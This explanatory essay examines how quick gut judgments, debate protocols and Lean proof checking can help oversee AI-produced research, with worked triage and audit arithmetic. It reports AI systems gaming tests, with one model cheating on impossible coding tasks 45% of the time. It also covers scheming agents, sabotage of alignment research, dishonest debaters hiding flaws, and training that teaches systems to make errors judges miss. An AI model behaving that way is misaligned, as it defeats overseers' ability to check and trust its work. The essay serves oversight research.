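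The likely cause, named in the title, is that people who expect an answer to be right tend to look for evidence that supports it and give that evidence too much weight. A reader with a gut feeling that an answer is wrong might show the same bias in the opposite direction, looking for flaws and exaggerating harmless ones. The experiments tested only confidence in the system's answers, so they don't show how often suspicion has this effect.

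In the other experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both possible answers instead of only for the answer the system had chosen. This made participants more accurate when the system was wrong but gave no overall advantage. People who reject more wrong answers may also reject more correct ones, and correct answers were more common.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from earlier studies in which simple methods of this kind had seemed to work better. They concluded that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

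## Could gut judgments serve as a cheap oversight signal?

AI systems produce technical results faster than people can check them, so a judgment that takes minutes is attractive even if it is often wrong. The argument for using gut judgments to oversee AI has five premises:

- The judgment carries information, meaning that judges flag a larger share of wrong results than of correct ones.
- It costs far less than a full check.
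- Different judges make different mistakes, so pooling their judgments helps.
- It stays informative when developers train AI systems against it.
- Somebody can do something useful with a flag.

How much each premise matters depends on how the gut judgments are used. In triage, flags decide which results get a full check. In an audit, the share of flagged results is used to estimate how many are wrong. A veto blocks every flagged result without a further check. As a training reward, the judgment determines which outputs the AI system learns to produce.

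### Triage on 1,000 results

In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and the judge flags 60% of the wrong results and 12% of the correct ones. Suppose a full check takes 10 hours and is always right, a gut judgment takes 12 minutes, and the reviewers have 2,000 hours.

If they skip the gut judgments and check 200 results at random, they find 20 errors. Judging every result first takes 200 hours and leaves time for 180 full checks. The judge flags 168 results, 60 of which are wrong. The other 12 checks go to unflagged results and will probably find one more error at most. Judging first finds about three times as many errors as random checking, but about 39 remain in the 820 results that nobody checked.

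The gain depends heavily on recall. In this table the false-alarm rate stays at 12%, and any spare checks go to unflagged results at random.

| Recall | Results flagged | Errors found in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, random checks | none | 20 |
| 60% | 168 | 61 |
| 30% | 138 | 33 |
| 16% | 124 | 21 |
| 14% | 122 | 20 |

In the previous section's example, the recall of gut judgments fell to 16% after training removed the conspicuous errors. At that recall, triage finds only about one more error than random checking. At 14%, it finds no more than random checking, because the time spent on gut judgments offsets the little information they provide.

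The time each judgment takes matters much less. With 60% recall, a judgment could take up to 4.3 hours before triage found no more errors than random checking. At that point, the reviewers could judge only 333 results and check the 56 they flagged, and they would find the same 20 errors as they would by checking at random. A language model's review of a patch costs a few cents, so the cost premise is the safest of the five. But the length of a full check matters too. If it took two hours instead of ten, the reviewers could check all 1,000 results and wouldn't need a judge.

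The evidence that gut judgments carry information is reasonable, but most of it comes from related tasks. A judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the Spanish doctors' alarm would find about 43 errors. Nobody has measured these rates for experts' first impressions of AI research.

A judgment can be well founded even if it doesn't identify a mistake. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments that end in a best guess instead of a proof. Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If nothing suggests that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, it is reasonable to guess that both hold with probability 1/(ln N)². This gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. Known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

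The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. That is wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The stated probability accounts for chance but not for a connection the reasoner overlooked, and an expert's "90% sure it's wrong" probably has the same limitation.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a claim and a set of such arguments and returns a probability. They list six properties it should have and know of no program with all six. Such a program would let reviewers inspect and dispute the reasons behind an estimate, which they can't do with a hunch.

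### What a second judge adds

A second opinion is most useful when time is short. With 1,000 hours instead of 2,000, reviewers working from one judge's flags find about 29 errors. If a second, equally good judge reads the 168 flagged results, and the two judges' mistakes are independent, both will flag 49 of them, 36 of which are wrong. By checking those 49 before the other flagged results, the reviewers find about 42 errors in all.

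If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the reviewers find 27 errors, slightly fewer than with one judge, because the second reading used up time and added no information.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Pooling human forecasters' judgments helped much less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent, and the Claude models that reviewed patches mostly caught the same bad ones. Before paying for a second judge, an editor should find out whether the two judges disagree for good reasons.

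### When to check, accept or reject

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when a quick score is enough and when to run a full check. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy needs only two thresholds. It accepts results that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a full check.

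The thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Let A be the cost, in hours of work, of accepting a wrong result, and B the cost of rejecting a correct one. For a result that has probability p of being wrong, the expected costs are

accept: A × p

reject: B × (1 − p)

full check: 10

and the best choice is the cheapest of the three. With the judge above, p is 36% for a flagged result and about 5% for an unflagged one. Suppose that correct results are too valuable to reject unchecked. If accepting a wrong result costs less than 28 hours, the reviewers should accept everything, including the flagged results. If it costs more than about 210 hours, they should check everything. The judge's opinion changes what they do only between those two figures.

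A veto makes sense in fewer cases. Rejecting a flagged result without checking it is better than checking it only if losing a correct result is less harmful than losing about 16 hours. That may be true of a patch that an AI system can rewrite in a minute, but it is unlikely to be true of a proof that solves an open problem. When no full check exists, rejecting a flagged result is better than accepting it if a wrong acceptance would do more than 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A hunch could therefore be a good enough reason to delay the release of a dangerous AI system, even though nearly two in three such flags would be false alarms. However, if nobody checks the rejected results, the judges never learn which of their flags were mistaken.

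Besides calibration, Kiyani and colleagues want the preliminary score to be sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. When scores cluster near the middle, most results still need the full check. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning and puzzles, a method built on the two thresholds was about as reliable as checking everything, with significantly fewer full checks. The theory treats the full check's verdict as correct.

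### Noticing that a judge has stopped working

An audit needs more than triage does, because it depends on knowing the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The estimate comes from

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the judge flags 16.8% of results, so the estimated error rate is (16.8 − 12)/(60 − 12), or 10%, which is correct. If recall then fell to 16% and nobody noticed, the judge would flag 12.4% of results. Using the same formula, the auditors would report an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is still 10%.

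The remedy is to give some results a full check whatever the judge thinks of them. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose fully checks a small random share of the results it would otherwise accept or reject, and adjusts its thresholds accordingly. Over a long run, it keeps both kinds of mistake near chosen limits, even if the judge is unreliable or later results change in response to earlier verdicts. If the judge becomes useless, the reviewers will have to do more full checks, but not many more errors will get through.

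Triage can also warn reviewers that the judge has got worse, because the flagged results get a full check anyway. When recall falls from 60% to 16%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 36% to 13%. The same drop would occur if the judge had not changed but the AI system had improved so much that only 3% of its results were wrong. Reviewers can tell these cases apart by using the fifty or so checks left over after the flags to examine random unflagged results. They would find about five errors if the judge had got worse and probably none or one if the system had improved.

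| Use | What it demands | What happens if the demand isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Recall well above the false-alarm rate, and a full check that works | Reviewers waste time |
| Audit | Known and stable recall and false-alarm rates | The estimate of errors is wrong |
| Veto | Few false alarms, or correct results that are cheap to lose | Good work disappears |
| Training reward | High recall for every kind of error the system could learn to make | The system learns to make errors that judges miss |

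Training demands the most reliable judgments because it changes the results the judge sees next. The experiments in which models became more convincing without becoming more accurate suggest that quick human judgments are often not reliable enough for this use. Developers who want to keep using a judgment for triage or audits therefore have good reason not to train on it.

### When nobody can find the mistake

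All these calculations assume that a full check determines whether the result is wrong. A flag is much less useful if reviewers search for the mistake and can't find it, as happened to three quarters of the programmers who were told that code they had already reviewed contained a vulnerability.

AI safety researchers ran into a severe form of this problem while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which is right. They hope the debaters will narrow a complicated dispute to a small claim that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute over a large patch. The debaters might narrow it to which version of a library the company uses, and the judge could look that up without reading the patch.

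Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In a simple case, a huge number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because (1) it has no factor below X and (2) it has none above X, apart from itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take impractically long.

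The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the primality test works. In this example, the judge might notice that searching for factors is much harder than following a short proof. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no similar feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from long, honest ones.

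Spot checks don't help much either. If one step of a 100-step argument is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, all ten will be correct 90% of the time. A judge who started with even odds that the argument was flawed, and found no error in those ten steps, should still put the chance of a flaw at 47%.

The honest debater in this story has a gut judgment that is certainly right but can't convince anyone with it. The words "something is wrong here" are evidence only if the speaker is more likely to say them about a flawed argument than a sound one. A referee with nothing to gain may meet that condition, but a debater rewarded for winning does not. A record of past objections would help the judge decide whom to believe, if someone eventually found out which ones were right.

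### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing what the sceptical debater has to do. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims and never has to choose which one is wrong. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator's probability is, but only if it named the right direction.

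Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and still rule out the original claim by stating that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round is at most about 4 points. So a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't gain much by hiding it.

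Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover without vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only under conditions that exclude many correct arguments.

One condition is that the prover can answer every subquestion that comes up. Another is stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number and smaller is better. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. But an argument that needs all 300 of its steps has ρ = 300.

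Splitting a long proof into small groups of steps lowers ρ at each level but adds levels. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. For a proof of 125 steps, split into fives three times, the guarantee is only 1/625. The estimator must be precise enough for such small rewards to matter, and the work it requires grows with the square of the precision.

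The number of subclaims at each level also has to stay small, because the estimator's complexity includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

If stability fails, the method rejects correct arguments but doesn't start accepting wrong ones. In the terms used for gut judgments, it raises more false alarms, but its recall doesn't fall. That may be acceptable for evidence that an AI system is safe, where a conclusion that depends on one delicate step deserves suspicion anyway. The method is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, since most of them depend on every step.

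The paper also had an error that initially went undetected. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the six authors found the mistake and corrected the definition.

### What is left to judge after a machine check

In mathematics, the alternative to better triage is to make full checks cheap enough to run on every proof. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Large projects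 are still expensive. A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation at one or two million dollars.

Once Lean accepts a proof, a hunch that one of the formal steps is wrong is almost certainly mistaken. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

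People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a slip into a Lean statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. If a statement asks only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be zero, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards. Six separate proof checkers correctly accepted the result, because the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

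A reader who felt uneasy about such a short proof could have found the problem in a minute by trying the number 20. This is a good use for a gut judgment because the reader can quickly test the suspicion on small cases.

Longer statements are much harder to judge. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard's blog reports no sign that anyone has checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is the existence of a proof, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

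Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is obvious to anyone who compares them. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than that. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it proved the full conjecture.

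The system that writes a proof may also write the formal statement being proved. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's tool takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and then proves it. A separate checker verifies the proof, but not the translation. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised mathematics, carries a notice that people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

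Checking a formal proof in Lean also doesn't verify the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. The formal proof establishes its theorem either way, but a referee who suspects a step in the paper could still be right. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and most sentences in most papers are far easier to resolve.

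Even if the formal statement is faithful and the proof matches it, mathematicians would still have to judge whether the work is worth having. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it. Some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable, and a correct proof may teach nobody anything. So reviewers of machine-checked work will probably spend less time looking for errors and more time asking whether the work is worth having, which is the question editors of top journals already ask first.

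### Research that no machine can check

Lean can't check whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents would help estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Developers would use the estimate to decide whether to deploy that AI.

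Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They still expect the research to contain more undetected errors than human work, for four reasons:

- Developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss.
- The agents make mistakes that a human wouldn't. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
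- Some solutions may rely on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter most when someone combines the evidence. Suppose the odds that a new system is safe start out even, and ten papers each double them. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same unproved assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Each paper could be flawless by itself, so even a perfect judge of individual papers would find nothing to flag.

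The four reasons are mostly arguments rather than measurements. Bowkis and colleagues do cite high error rates in recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. But people detected that cheating, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The evidence that training can hide errors comes from experiments like those in the previous section, which used much simpler tasks than research.

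Their most serious objection is that safety assessments lack the feedback that physics has. In physics, later experiments eventually expose a wrong idea. The corresponding test for a safety assessment is to deploy the system, and a mistake could then be catastrophic. Without that feedback, triage loses the full check it relies on. Experts have also had little chance to learn which features of a safety argument tend to indicate that it is wrong, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition are not met.

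Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, who criticise a plan that his 2025 proposals for automating alignment research helped inspire. He wants AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not research too advanced for anyone to judge. Much of this work consists of experiments, which he thinks people can assess about as well as they assess biology or physics. He considers conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to worry about, harder to evaluate because people can only think and argue about it, and they have a weak record in fields where that is the only way to evaluate work.

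Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the tools for judging the rest. Many automated experiments could test which oversight methods catch errors and how models generalise from tasks that people can grade to tasks they can't. He also expects companies to invest heavily in evaluation, since they need it to automate other sciences. He thinks the plan could still fail in several ways, including if AI systems sabotage the research or time runs out.

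Both sides think conceptual judgments are the hard part, but they disagree about how long those judgments can be put off. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that expert-level AI researchers can be built without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers need conceptual judgments from the start, to decide what an experiment shows about behaviour outside the laboratory and how to combine results that share assumptions. Carlsmith agrees that fitting the evidence together is partly conceptual, which makes it hard to defend his plan against this objection.

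One experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would help answer this question. One team would use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. If the second team also recorded a verdict on each paper before searching it for errors, and some of the papers had no planted errors, the experiment would measure the recall and false-alarm rate of gut judgments on this kind of work.

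### Is evaluating easier than producing?

The disagreement rests on an older one about whether good work is easier to recognise than to produce. If it is, people could supervise AI researchers who are better than they are.

Both sides use cryptography as an example. Optimists point out that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than finding it. Sceptics reply that this leaves out the work of learning what a good cipher looks like. Researchers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must resist before anyone could design AES, which protects much of the internet. One sceptic guesses that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as that research. Nobody can prove that AES is secure, even now.

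A claim that something has a flaw is usually easier to check than a claim that it has none. An attack on a cipher either recovers the message or doesn't, just as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture either works or doesn't. Judging that a cipher has no weakness is a claim about every attack that anyone might invent. The same difference applies in alignment research. A person can usually examine a particular danger that an AI reviewer says a safety argument overlooks, but if the reviewer says that nothing is missing, the person has no specific claim to examine and has to rely on how well the reviewer has done on arguments whose flaws were already known.
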